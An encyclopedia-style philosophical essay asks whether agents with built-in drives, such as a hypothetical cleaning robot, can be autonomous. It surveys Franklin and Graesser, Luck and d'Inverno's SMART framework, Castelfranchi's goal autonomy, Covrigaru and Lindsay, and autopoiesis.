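# Can an agent with built-in drives be autonomous? Degrees of autonomy and Sloman's account of free will

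## What is the problem about built-in drives?

Autonomy means self-government. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the word first became prominent in ancient Greece, where it described city-states that ruled themselves. Philosophers now apply it to people who act from aims that are in some sense their own, and engineers apply it to cars, vacuum cleaners and computer programs. In both uses, the origin of the aims is a problem, because every animal or machine that acts does so from basic motives it did not choose. Evolution gave animals hunger and fear, and designers give machines something comparable.

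Whether an agent with built-in drives can govern itself is a question in the philosophy of action, the free will debate and the theory of artificial intelligence (AI). Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, argued in 1988 that agents differ in many aspects of their design, and that no single line divides the free ones from the unfree. The computer scientist Stan Franklin later read those differences as degrees of free will. Others think there is a sharp line, and some of them think nobody is free.

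### Agents, drives and goals

An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them from something like motives. People in computing have always used the word more loosely. In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) counted even a coffee cup as an agent while it held somebody's coffee, because it then served somebody's purpose. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025) compares two other definitions. A software firm defines an agent as any system that lets a language model decide the order of a program's steps, and a news site defines it as software that can reason and perform business tasks. The narrower definition, which requires sensing and something like motives, excludes the cup but includes people, dogs and many robots.

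A drive is a basic source of motivation that evolution, design or training has put into an agent. The agent's goals arise from its drives, and each goal is a particular state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about. For example, a robot that cleans the floors of a house might have built-in drives to clean, to keep its battery charged and to avoid stairs. The robot can never complete the drive to clean, but it can complete goals that arise from that drive, such as a kitchen floor without crumbs. When the battery runs low, the charging drive produces the goal of being on the dock. If the way to the dock runs along the landing, the drive to avoid stairs produces the goal of staying clear of the top step.

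Luck and d'Inverno, who call drives "motivations", illustrate the same distinction with greed, which specifies no state of the world but may lead somebody to form the goal of robbing a bank. They also describe a robot much like the cleaner. It fits tyres to cars on a production line, and its motivations are achievement, hunger (for power) and self-preservation. When its power runs low, it drops the goal of attaching a tyre and generates the goal of recharging. When it is about to overheat, it generates the goal of pausing.

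An agent can have a drive that nobody wrote down. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, credits a thermostat with one drive, to keep the temperature within a range, and that drive is just the way the device works. Virtual Mattie, a program that Franklin and colleagues built to send seminar announcements, has about six drives, all explicit in its design. Franklin adds that designers tend to hardwire drives without documenting them and apparently without thinking about them. The cleaning robot's drive to avoid stairs might be just a downward-facing sensor that cuts power to the wheels.

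Removing an agent's built-in drives would not make it freer. Luck and d'Inverno point out that a robot with power but no goal could use its moving parts only randomly. Franklin also holds that every agent must have built-in drives, because they supply the fundamental motivation for whatever it does. Without its three drives, the cleaning robot would be just an object that moves at random or stays still.

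### Three uses of "autonomous"

The manufacturer of the cleaning robot will call it autonomous because it gets round the house without anyone steering it. In robotics and the AI industry, autonomy usually means this kind of independence, the ability to carry out a task without help or instruction, wherever the task came from. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who gives as a clear case of an autonomous agent a program that receives high-level instructions and then plans, uses tools and works through many steps. Somebody else supplies the instructions, and the program is independent in how it carries them out. Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on the ethics of AI, likewise separates a metaphysically demanding autonomy from a milder kind, which self-driving cars and some weapons have because people give them a good deal of control in one domain.

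An agent can have either independence or self-government without having the other. A woman who cannot get out of bed without a carer may still decide everything that matters about how she lives. The cleaning robot needs no such help, but the dispute is about whether it decides anything in that sense.

From here on, "autonomy" means self-government, or acting from aims that are in some sense the agent's own. The difficulty is saying in what sense. In politics it is fairly easy to tell the ruler from the intruder. When an army dictates which laws a president approves, the army and the president are separate parties with their own standpoints. A single agent contains no second party, and the urge that overpowers an addict is still the addict's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), every account of autonomy tries to separate influences that undermine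 self-government, with brainwashing and addiction as the usual examples, from those that merely play a part in it. No one escapes influence, since everything people do is a response to circumstances they did not control. The cleaning robot returns to its dock because its charging drive produced that goal, and no one ordered it to. One can describe the robot as following its own aim, or as following the manufacturer's aim, built in months earlier.

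The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Free Will* gives the standard definition of free will as the kind of control over their actions that people need in order to be responsible for them. The responsibility that philosophers mostly argue about here is deserving praise or blame, apart from any good that praising or blaming might do. If the robot knocks over a vase, its owner may block off the room or send the machine back, and either may work, but few owners would think the robot deserved it. Free will in this sense overlaps with self-government but is not the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can govern herself while being unable to appreciate the difference between right and wrong. It seems that such a person can do wrong without being to blame.

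Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) think that mistakes arise when engineers borrow the word "autonomous" from human life. Engineers use it to describe how a machine functions, but when applied to people it has normative force. For example, calling a patient's refusal of treatment autonomous gives the doctors a reason to respect it. Someone who moves from the technical use to the human one infers what ought to be from what a machine can do.

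Much of the debate about free will concerns determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Incompatibilists hold that if determinism is true, nobody has free will, and compatibilists deny this. As defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for incompatibilism* (2003), both views are about what would follow from determinism, so one can hold either without deciding whether determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives two reasons to worry about determinism. If only one future is possible, nobody could have done otherwise, and if conditions sufficient for an action existed before the agent was born, the agent is not its ultimate source. Compatibilists have been answering such worries since antiquity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002),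 the Stoic Chrysippus held that an action is up to you when it comes about through your own choice, grounded in how you see your options, even if earlier causes determined that choice.

The problem with built-in drives resembles the worry about ultimate sources, but it does not depend on determinism. Suppose the makers fit the cleaning robot with a truly random device that selects between cleaning and charging whenever the two drives are equally strong. The past no longer fixes what the robot will do, but the robot still did not choose its drive to clean.

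### The puzzle

The difficulty can now take the form of an argument.

1. An autonomous agent acts from aims of its own.
2. An agent's aims all come, directly or through other aims, from its drives.
3. No agent chose its first drives.
4. An aim is an agent's own only so far as the agent chose it and chose the drives behind it.
5. Autonomy is all or nothing: an agent whose aims are not wholly its own is not autonomous.
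6. So no agent is autonomous.

People who find the argument persuasive often state only the first three premises and the conclusion. They leave the fourth and fifth implicit, although most of the disagreement is about those two.

Agents can take on aims from one another without contradicting premise 2, because they do so only through drives or concerns they already have. When the owner presses a button marked "study", the robot goes to clean the study only because it already has a drive to clean. A person who takes up a friend's cause does so because she already cares about the friend, the cause, or being thought loyal.

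The case for premise 3 is that choosing requires a motive, and an agent has none before its first drives. Agents can revise their drives later, but they do so in light of drives they already have. Aristotle's account of character faces a version of this problem. He held that a person's character results partly from their earlier choices, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's history of free will objects that this seems to "pass the buck", since an earlier character produced those choices. The human form of the problem is called the paradox of self-creation, a name that appears in the title of *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2009).

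Galen Strawson makes a closely related argument, the "Basic Argument", in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994). He argues that nothing can be the cause of itself, but that to be truly responsible for what you do, you would have to be the cause of yourself, at least in certain crucial mental respects, so nobody is truly responsible. Klemick's *Two Sorts of Self-Creation* gives a version that starts from the ordinary thought that you do what you do because of the way you are. Strawson holds that the argument works whether or not determinism is true. But its conclusion is about responsibility, and getting from there to a conclusion about self-government takes something like premises 4 and 5. A person could accept everything Strawson says about blame and still doubt both premises.

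The premises apply to humans as well as machines. The engineer who gave the cleaning robot its drives perhaps acted from curiosity, ambition and the need for a wage, which stem from drives the engineer did not choose either. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, place humans, with their multiple and conflicting drives, at one end of a range and thermostats, with their absurdly simple control structure, at the other. Thomas Aquinas came to a similar starting point from theology. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, he thought that nature directs human beings to certain general ends, and that their freedom arises when they consider the various means to those ends.

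So anyone who argues that the robot's built-in drives prevent it from being autonomous must either say the same of people or find a relevant difference. An obvious candidate is that somebody chose the robot's drives for a purpose, whereas nobody chose ours. That may matter a great deal, but the argument above does not use it, and showing that it matters would take a separate argument.

### Where the answers divide

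Many philosophers reject premise 4, the claim that "own" means "chosen". Coherentists, for instance, hold that a motive is the agent's own when it fits her point of view on what she is doing. Some locate that point of view in her desires about which of her desires should move her, others in her judgments about what is worth doing. How she came by it is irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this view, an addict who has no objection to her addiction is autonomous when she takes the drug, however irresistible the craving, while an addict who would rather resist is not. By the same standard, a mother's love for her children can be entirely her own although she never chose it.

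The cleaning robot still doesn't count as autonomous on this view. It has a drive to clean but no attitude towards having that drive, so the drive has nothing to cohere with. Luck and d'Inverno also drop the demand for choice, but they count the robot as autonomous. On their definition, an agent is autonomous if it generates goals from its own motivations instead of adopting them from other agents, and the robot does that every time its battery runs down. Giving up premise 4 therefore leaves open what should replace it.

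If origins never matter, a thorough enough brainwasher could install both a motive and the point of view that endorses it, and the victim would still count as governing herself. Some philosophers respond to this problem by adding conditions on how an agent may acquire her attitudes. They then have to say which histories are harmless without relying on the notion of autonomy they are trying to explain.

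Another group rejects premise 5, that autonomy is all or nothing. This group includes Sloman, who argues against a single dividing line, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. On Boden's view, as Wheeler sets it out, an agent's autonomy increases with three things: how much its own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arise within it rather than from an outside design, and how much it can reflect on them and change them. A cleaning robot that learned the layout of a house for itself would be slightly more autonomous than one that came with a map.

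Rejecting only premise 5 is not enough to show that any agent is autonomous. If an aim belongs to an agent only so far as the agent chose the drives behind it, and every chosen drive traces back to unchosen ones, then a strict reader of premise 4 can put everyone's degree of autonomy at zero. Defenders of degrees therefore have to measure something other than whether an agent chose its original drives, as Boden does. Wheeler, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, supports this approach by arguing that controlling something does not require controlling all the causes that act on it. A skilled footballer, for example, can use a wind she did not make to bend a free kick into the goal. The comparison is good up to a point, but unlike the wind, which affects how the player gets what she wants, a drive determines what she wants.

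Finally, one can accept premises 4 and 5. Strawson accepts the parallel conclusion about responsibility. On the incompatibilist account of autonomy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whenever events beyond our control determine our motives, the power of those motives over us does not come from our authority. Mind control only makes this easier to notice. Some incompatibilists try to avoid the conclusion by denying premise 2. They say that people have a special power to bring about a motive without anything earlier determining them to do so, so not every aim comes from a drive. Most philosophers find that power too obscure to accept.

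Those who accept the conclusion need not disagree with the manufacturer, since the robot still cleans floors independently. But they do have to explain the difference between the brainwashing victim and her sister, who grew up with much the same unchosen drives but was not brainwashed. If neither woman is autonomous, that difference remains and needs another name.

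## How can an agent with built-in drives have goals of its own?

In the mid-1990s two pairs of computer scientists argued that an agent gets goals of its own from its built-in drives. Franklin and Graesser wanted to distinguish software agents from ordinary programs, while Luck and d'Inverno wanted a formal vocabulary for systems in which many agents pass tasks to one another. Both pairs ask whether an agent's goals come from its drives or from somebody else's instructions. They don't require the agent to choose its drives, so they reject premise 4 of the puzzle.

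### Franklin and Graesser's definition

Franklin and Graesser first compared ten definitions of an agent then in use and tried several on a payroll program. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. If input counts as sensing and output as acting, every program is an agent, including the payroll program.

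Their own definition has more conditions. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions can affect what it senses later.

The definition includes the environment because the same thing can be an agent in one place and not in another. A robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in a room without light. The environment need not be physical. Sumpy, a program that Franklin and two colleagues wrote to tidy files, works inside the file system of a UNIX computer. It senses by issuing commands, such as the one that lists a directory's contents, and acts by compressing some files and backing up others. Virtual Mattie, the program that announces seminars, senses only incoming email and acts by writing to organisers, sending announcements and updating a mailing list.

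Acting is more than causing a change. Franklin points out that a planet changes its surroundings as it moves but does not act, and that when a hammer hits a nail, the carpenter acts. Similarly, the person who runs the payroll program acts, using the program as an instrument.

The payroll program also runs once and then stops until someone calls it again, and the cheques it prints normally don't affect its next input. It therefore fails two conditions, that an agent acts over time and that it affects what it will sense later. An ordinary spell checker fails them too, but Franklin and Graesser think one that monitored typing and corrected mistakes as they were made might well pass.

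The most important condition for autonomy is that an agent has its own agenda. Franklin and Graesser use "own agenda" for both the evolved drives of humans and animals and the goals that another agent designed into software. An agent can therefore have its own agenda without having written it, as long as it acts on that agenda without needing anyone to supply its input or interpret its output.

### Drives as the roots of a forest

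Franklin later explained where the agenda comes from. He holds that the overriding task of a mind is to produce the next action, and that it selects actions to serve its drives. He pictures a complex agent's motives as a forest in the computing sense, a set of separate trees. Each tree has a drive at its root, which branches into high-level goals, and those can branch into subgoals. The tips of all the branches make up the agent's agenda.

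One of Virtual Mattie's built-in drives is to get seminar announcements out on time. This drive might produce the goal of completing next week's announcement by Friday, with a subgoal of finding out the title of Tuesday's talk. The program might then email the organiser to ask for the title. The subgoal explains the email, the goal explains the subgoal, and the drive explains the goal. The program has no further reason for getting announcements out on time, although its designers had one.

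When the title arrives, that branch is complete, but the root remains. The designers could not have known which organiser would forget to send a title in which week. So an agent with six fixed drives can have any number of goals, including ones nobody foresaw, which makes it more plausible that the goals are its own even though the drives were built in.

Drives can take very different forms inside an agent. Sumpy's designers hardwired its four drives in software, as firmly as a thermostat's. One layer of the program wanders from directory to directory, one compresses files, one makes backups, and one suspends activity when other users need the computer. The layers hardly communicate, and Franklin and Graesser count each of them as an agent in its own right. Saying that Sumpy has a drive to compress files just describes a simple causal mechanism. Virtual Mattie's explicit drives affect its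 actions less directly.

On Franklin's account, what an agent learns still depends on its drives. An action that brings the agent closer to satisfying a drive becomes more likely in the same context, and an action that takes it further away becomes less likely. In humans and many animals, this happens partly through pleasure and pain. Franklin thinks it is misguided to say that the environment provides the reinforcement. A biscuit rewards a dog only because the dog has a drive to eat, so a trick it learns for the biscuit also stems from that drive.

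Franklin admits that his design for an agent leaves out the goal generators, the mechanisms that grow the trees. Luck and d'Inverno supply one.

### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

Their framework was later named SMART (Structured and Modular Agents and Relationship Types). *Autonomy: Variable and Generative* (Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, 2003) gives its simplest form, which describes every entity by four sets: its attributes, the actions it can perform, its goals, and its motivations (the paper's word for drives). What kind of thing an entity is depends on which of the last three sets are empty (∅).

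- Object = an entity with actions ≠ ∅
- Agent = an object with goals ≠ ∅
- Autonomous agent = an agent with motivations ≠ ∅

Every autonomous agent is therefore an agent, and every agent is an object. An object without goals is a "neutral object", and an agent without motivations is a "server agent". A knife in a drawer is a neutral object that is solid, silver-coloured and able to cut. When somebody uses it to cut a steak, it becomes a server agent because it serves that person's goal. Nothing in the knife has to represent that goal. The tyre-fitting robot is an autonomous agent because it has motivations.

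Nearly every agent, in the narrower sense of "agent", is autonomous by Luck and d'Inverno's test, because the test requires little more than having something like motives.

Luck and d'Inverno formally define a goal as a set of attributes that describes how the world should be. A motivation doesn't describe a state of the world, so they define it as a basic type with no internal structure. Their distinction between these two levels draws partly on Sloman, who had written about motive generators, mechanisms that produce new motives.

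### A worked example

Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe represent each motivation by a triple ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is the kind of motivation, v is a number giving its strength, and b indicates whether that strength is fixed or variable. They mention that an agent could act on a motivation only when its strength exceeds a threshold, or act on whichever motivation is strongest at the moment.

Suppose the makers of the cleaning robot use the strongest-drive rule. They fix the cleaning drive at 5 and set the charging drive at ten times the fraction of the battery that is empty. When the battery is 80 per cent full, the triples are ⟨cleaning, 5, fixed⟩ and ⟨charging, 2, variable⟩, so the robot cleans. At 50 per cent the two drives are equal. At 40 per cent the charging drive is 6, so the robot generates the goal of being on its dock.

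The drive to avoid stairs takes more care to set because its strength has to change with the robot's position, from close to zero in the middle of a room to 9 at the top step. If the makers fix it at 9, on the grounds that a fall is always bad, it will be the strongest drive all day and the robot will do nothing except keep away from the stairs. Whatever the strength of the stairs drive, the strongest-drive rule can also make the robot oscillate between charging and cleaning. The robot charges until the battery passes 50 per cent, when cleaning becomes the stronger drive, then leaves the dock and turns back a minute later. Franklin thought that complex agents need a further layer that monitors their other parts and keeps them from oscillating.

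*Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) describes a subtler procedure. The agent has a store of known goals. A function gives every candidate set of goals a number, its motivational effect, which depends on the agent's set of motivations, M, and its set of current goals, G. The agent finds the set S in its store for which effect(M, G, S) is greatest and adds it to its current goals, so that its new set of goals is G ∪ S.

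Luck and d'Inverno do not specify the function. One simple choice is to multiply the strength of each drive by the share of it that the goals would relieve, then add the results. A negative share means that pursuing the goals would strengthen the drive, as cleaning strengthens the drive to charge. Suppose the robot is nowhere near the stairs and has three feasible sets of goals.

| Candidate goals | Share of cleaning drive relieved | Share of charging drive relieved | Effect at 80% battery (strengths 5 and 2) | Effect at 40% battery (strengths 5 and 6) |
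|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean kitchen floor | 0.8 | −0.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Full battery | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Clean hall floor and full battery | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 6.9 |

At 80 per cent charge, the robot takes on the goal of a clean kitchen floor. At 40 per cent, it takes on the goals of a clean hall floor and a full battery, whereas under the strongest-drive rule it would have gone past the dirt to the dock. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe add that an agent should not generate a goal that conflicts with those it has, unless it would do better to drop some of them. Because a full battery is one of its goals, the robot does not leave the dock as soon as the charge passes 50 per cent.

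The robot's goal of cleaning the hall came from the strengths of its drives and the state of its battery, not from an instruction. With the battery in a different state, the same drives could have produced a different goal. But the robot's makers set the strength of its cleaning drive to 5.

### How goals pass from one agent to another

Much of what agents do serves goals that came from elsewhere. In an example from Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, Steve is using a cup as a paperweight when Mark wants it for tea. Mark may have to negotiate with Steve, but not with the cup. He can try to drink from the cup without moving it, ask Steve to release it, or take it and risk a quarrel.

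An autonomous agent must have something to gain from adopting another agent's goals. Luck and d'Inverno specify that it adopts them only if no other set of goals in its store would have a greater motivational effect. A researcher who needs a co-author must therefore persuade a colleague, who may refuse.

If the makers built the cleaning robot to this specification, it could also refuse its owner's requests. Suppose the owner presses the button marked "study", and cleaning the study would relieve the robot's drives as much as cleaning the kitchen. At 80 per cent battery the effect is 3.6 and nothing else scores higher, so the robot can adopt the goal. At 40 per cent the effect is only 2.8, so the robot carries on to the hall and the dock, which most owners would report as a fault.

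A person can also serve a goal without adopting it. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe imagine Steve knocking Mark out and propping him up as a hat stand. Mark now serves the goal of holding hats, much as the cup served the goal of holding down papers. But the goal did not come from his motivations, and he never agreed to it.

If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Luck and d'Inverno end it with agents that generate goals from motivations, which do not derive from other goals. For example, the cup holds tea because Mark wants tea, and Mark wants tea because he is thirsty. His thirst is a motivation, not a goal he adopted from another agent.

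This argument shows that if the chains are finite, some goals must start with an agent that did not adopt them from another. It does not show that the agent governs itself in pursuing them. The robot's goal can also be traced further back, since the robot has a drive to clean because its makers had the goal of selling a machine that cleans. Motivations are basic inside the agent, but the regress argument gives no reason to stop the explanation at the agent's boundary.

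### Absolute autonomy and degrees of independence

Luck and d'Inverno reject premise 4 but keep premise 5, that autonomy is all or nothing. They write that it "either exists or it does not". In their view, an agent either can generate its own goals or cannot, regardless of context.

Independence comes in degrees. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe describe a proposal by the computer scientists Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin to measure it by an agent's share in making decisions. On this measure, an agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, one that decides jointly has less as the number of participants grows, and one that only follows commands has none. The scale is useful to people who want to hand over more decisions as they come to trust an agent, as an employer does with a new employee. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe accept it as a practical approximation to autonomy, but not as autonomy itself.

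Their reason is that depending on others does not take away an agent's goals. A researcher who cannot finish a paper without help still wants to finish it. Someone may have her own reasons for letting an expert decide, and Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe say that people do this all the time. An agent can even generate the goal of submitting to another's authority.

The difference between dependence and self-government does not make autonomy absolute. The definition draws a sharp line because it depends only on whether an agent's set of motivations is empty, but how much of the agent's activity comes from those motivations is a matter of degree. A model of the cleaning robot that generates only the goal of charging, and takes every cleaning job from its owner, has a motivation. It therefore meets the definition as fully as the model that decides for itself which floors to clean, although the owner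 settles most of what the first model does. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe mention possible degrees of goal generation only in a parenthesis, to set them aside.

Franklin and Graesser remark that only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries, and they expect their own definition to fail in borderline cases.

### Castelfranchi's goal autonomy

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi drew a similar contrast, which Luck and d'Inverno cite. His *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) distinguished executive autonomy from motivational autonomy, which he later called "goal autonomy". In a commentary for Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012), *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, he explained that a system with goal autonomy follows its own internal motives, while a system without it executes orders and can at most choose when and by what means. A delivery robot that finds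 its own way to whatever address the sender enters has only executive autonomy.

For Castelfranchi, autonomy is always autonomy from somebody or something, in some respect and in some context. The cleaning robot is autonomous from its owner about when it charges, but not about where the electricity comes from. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) connect an agent's autonomy with its powers and resources. They argue that joining a group or organisation limits an agent's autonomy but may also increase it, by giving the agent powers it lacked. Luck and d'Inverno's account gives only a single yes or no, while this one can also describe a robot that generates only one kind of goal as autonomous about charging and hardly at all about cleaning.

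Castelfranchi also considers beliefs, which hardly figure in the SMART definitions. His 1995 design protects an agent from outside influence with what he calls a double filter, which gives the agent control over both its beliefs and its goals. He notes that promises and threats cannot change what somebody believes. A bully can make a child say that the earth is flat, but the child will still believe that it is round. To change the child's mind, the bully needs something that looks like evidence. This matters for autonomy because false evidence can steer an agent even if nobody has touched its drives. If a prankster keeps a picture of crumbs in front of the robot's camera, the robot's own drive to clean will generate the goal of cleaning a spotless kitchen.

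An agent can have goals of its own without being selfish. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) defines goal adoption as coming to have a goal because one believes that another agent has it. A baker bakes a customer's loaf for money, partners help each other towards a common goal, and occasionally somebody helps with no further end. In each case the adopter has a motive for adopting the goal. Castelfranchi thinks it remarkable that self-regulating systems can adopt one another's goals at all.

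### Does admitting the thermostat empty the concept?

Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat and a bacterium both satisfy their definition. "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes," they write. A critic can reply that if a thermostat pursues its own agenda, "own" means very little, and it is not very informative to say that people have their own agendas too.

The definition excludes hammers, planets, payroll programs and most spell checkers, but Franklin and Graesser concede that the class of agents is still too large to be useful. They propose to narrow it by adding properties such as learning, mobility, communication and a believable personality. Their list also includes "autonomous", meaning that an agent exercises control over its own actions, but every agent has that property by definition. Their account therefore distinguishes agents from mere programs, but not self-governing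 agents from other agents. Most of the other properties would not help, since being able to move from one computer to another, for example, does not make a program more self-governing.

Luck and d'Inverno seem able to exclude the thermostat. By their definitions, a room between 19 and 21 degrees is a goal and not a motivation, because it is a describable state of the world. The thermostat would then be a server agent for whoever sets the dial. But they define their factory robot's hunger in terms of maintaining power levels, and a battery above 30 per cent is just as describable as a room above 19 degrees. If the thermostat has no motivation, it is hard to see how the robot's hunger can be one.

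Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, offer a better diagnosis. They distinguish goals that an agent can finish from "homeostatic" goals, which it has to keep achieving. Asking someone to do the dishes gives them a goal they can finish, while telling them to always keep clean dishes in the cabinets gives them a homeostatic one. The thermostat's goal is homeostatic, like hunger. Covrigaru and Lindsay think autonomous systems generally have homeostatic goals, but that one is not enough. An autonomous system has to choose among several top-level goals, meaning goals that are not steps towards one another.

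Covrigaru and Lindsay's main example of a system that isn't autonomous is the chess computer, which they say has a "one-track mind". It may choose among many subgoals, but they all serve the goal of winning the game. The thermostat isn't autonomous for the same reason. The cleaning robot is, because cleaning, charging and avoiding stairs are separate goals. Sumpy perhaps is too, if suspending its other layers when the computer is busy counts as a choice. Covrigaru and Lindsay regard autonomy as a matter of degree. They also say it is "in the eye of the beholder", because it belongs to a description of a system and not to the system itself. On that view, the cleaning robot might be autonomous as its owner describes it but not as its engineer does, which is awkward for anyone who wants to know whether the robot governs itself.

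Requiring several top-level goals accounts for the difference between the thermostat and a dog, but it does not explain what makes a goal one's own. Suppose an engineer gives the thermostat a second drive, to control humidity, but too little power to run the heater and the dehumidifier together. The device now has two top-level goals and a mechanism for selecting between them, but it is hardly any closer to governing itself. A father who gives up everything else to search for his missing child has only one aim left, yet few people would say that the aim is any less his.

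### Is it enough that goals arise inside?

Covrigaru and Lindsay argue that it makes no difference to a system's autonomy whether its goals were built in or acquired. Someone who chooses to go to the movies instead of watching television at home makes an autonomous decision even if both goals existed beforehand. Covrigaru and Lindsay also say that every goal in a deterministic system depends in some way on the system's initial structure. If autonomy required goals with no such source, nobody would be autonomous.

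This is a good argument against requiring new goals, but it does not show that a goal is the agent's own just because it arises inside the agent. In *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, Luck and d'Inverno report the roboticist Luc Steels's view that most robots are merely automatic because they remain under their designers' control. Luck and d'Inverno themselves hold that nobody can control an autonomous agent from outside, by definition, but that designers can give it motivations which guide its behaviour from within, so that "control is on-board".

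It is unclear how much difference it makes to put the control inside the robot. Suppose one robot cleans the kitchen every evening because its owner sends it an order at six o'clock, and another does so because its makers gave it a cleaning drive that peaks at six. By Luck and d'Inverno's test, the robot with the drive generates its own goal and the robot with the order adopts one. They might reply that a drive responds to circumstances, since the robot will charge first if its battery is low. But the owner could send a single order on the first day that covers every evening and makes exceptions for a low battery, a clean floor and a sleeping cat. With enough exceptions, the order does everything the drive does, and the two differ only in when the instruction arrived and in what form.

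Castelfranchi's relational view handles this case better. In deciding when to clean, the robot with the drive is autonomous from its owner but not from its makers. That explains why it seems right to describe the robot as following its own aim and also as following the manufacturer's. Still, the relational view does not settle whether an aim can be fully the agent's own if somebody else installed it. Castelfranchi groups evolved goals, motives chosen by a designer and goals written in from outside under one heading, "inborn/given", which includes both a person's fear of heights and a robot's drive to avoid stairs.

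Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe end by proposing that, to give users more control over autonomous agents, future research look for ways of coercing the agents into certain decisions, possibly including some analogue of drugging or hypnosis. This proposal raises a difficulty for their definition of autonomy. An agent treated this way would still meet the definition, provided it generated goals from whatever motivations it now had, because the definition requires only that an agent have some motivations, regardless of how it acquired them.

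The brainwashed woman and her sister therefore get their goals in the same way. Each has drives, generates goals from them, and adopts other people's goals only when her drives give her a reason to. If only one of them governs herself, the difference must lie in something other than where their goals arise. One proposal is that, to govern itself, an agent must also produce and maintain the mechanism that generates its goals.

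## Must an autonomous agent produce and maintain itself?

The cleaning robot generates goals, but its makers assembled it, including the mechanism that generates its goals. When a wheel motor wears out, somebody else has to replace it. A living cell, by contrast, makes its own parts. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela started a tradition that traces autonomy to this difference. This tradition leads to the strongest denial that designed robots can be autonomous, because a robot that does not make itself has only the identity its designer gave it.

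### How a cell makes itself

Maturana and Varela called self-production "autopoiesis". *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) quotes a later definition, in which an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. These components continuously regenerate the network that produces them, and they make the system a distinguishable unit in the domain where it exists.

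A bacterium, for example, takes in sugar, and its enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) break the sugar down for energy and raw material. The cell uses these to build new enzymes and the fatty molecules of its membrane. The membrane separates the cell from its surroundings and keeps the enzymes close enough together for the reactions to continue. The enzymes and the membrane both decay, so the cell has to keep replacing them, which it can do only while enough of them still work. The cleaning robot, by contrast, cleans floors but does not make any of its own parts.

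Varela (1979) wanted a definition of autonomy that did not depend on chemistry. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, he proposed that every autonomous system is organisationally closed, meaning that its processes depend on one another to occur and together form a recognisable unit. These processes need not physically build anything, so a nervous system might qualify.

Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, give a test for closure. For each process in the system, at least one other process in the system must help make it possible, although things from outside, such as sugar, may help too. They add that the system must be precarious, meaning that its processes would run down if the network did not sustain them.

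Closure is supposed to exclude tornadoes and convection cells, which, as *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction* (2025) points out, organise themselves without being autonomous. But the cleaning robot nearly meets the closure condition. Its battery drives its wheels, and its wheels take it to the dock that charges the battery. Each process needs the other, and both run down if the loop is broken.

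Di Paolo and Iizuka accept an even simpler case, a cycle of chemical reactions that sustains itself as long as it has supplies. They think such a cycle has its own identity but gives no basis for talking about behaviour, and they expect to have to refine the definition to account for physical self-construction. That refinement would exclude the robot. With a flat battery it is still a robot, and somebody can restart it a year later, whereas a cell that goes without energy for long enough falls apart.

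### Following the designer's laws

In *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents* (1997), Tim Smithers complained that robotics had lost an important concept by using "autonomous" for properties that already had better names. In biology, philosophy, ethics and law, autonomy roughly means making one's own laws, and it is connected with having an identity of one's own. The cleaning robot regulates itself when it goes to charge at 40 per cent, but it is not autonomous by this standard because it did not make the rule.

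Smithers also argued on practical grounds that a robot that merely regulates itself will not cope well in the places where people live. These places are stable on a large scale but unpredictable in detail, so the robot will often meet situations it has never experienced. This prediction has held up poorly, at least for software. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) accept that language models hold open conversations and can pick up a task from a single example, although they deny that the models are autonomous.

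Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that an autonomous system follows laws that its own activity has set up. If a designer has fully specified a system, and the system cannot regenerate its own make-up, then it can follow only the laws in the design, however well it performs. A system that "has no say" in its own organisation is like a train on rails. Learning does not change this, because at some level the system will reach a limit, set by the designer, on how it can change. The cleaning robot may learn that the kitchen is dirtiest on Sundays, but learning will not remove its drive to clean unless its makers allowed for that.

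People have such limits too, since nobody can learn to do without sleep. Di Paolo and Iizuka answer that an autonomous system's limits result partly from its own dynamics, as a human body's do, since the body grows and repairs itself. But "partly" is a weak condition, because a robot that stops entering the hall after several collisions there has also helped to produce its own limits. To exclude the robot, they have to insist that an autonomous system must produce itself and not just some of its habits, which their opponents deny.

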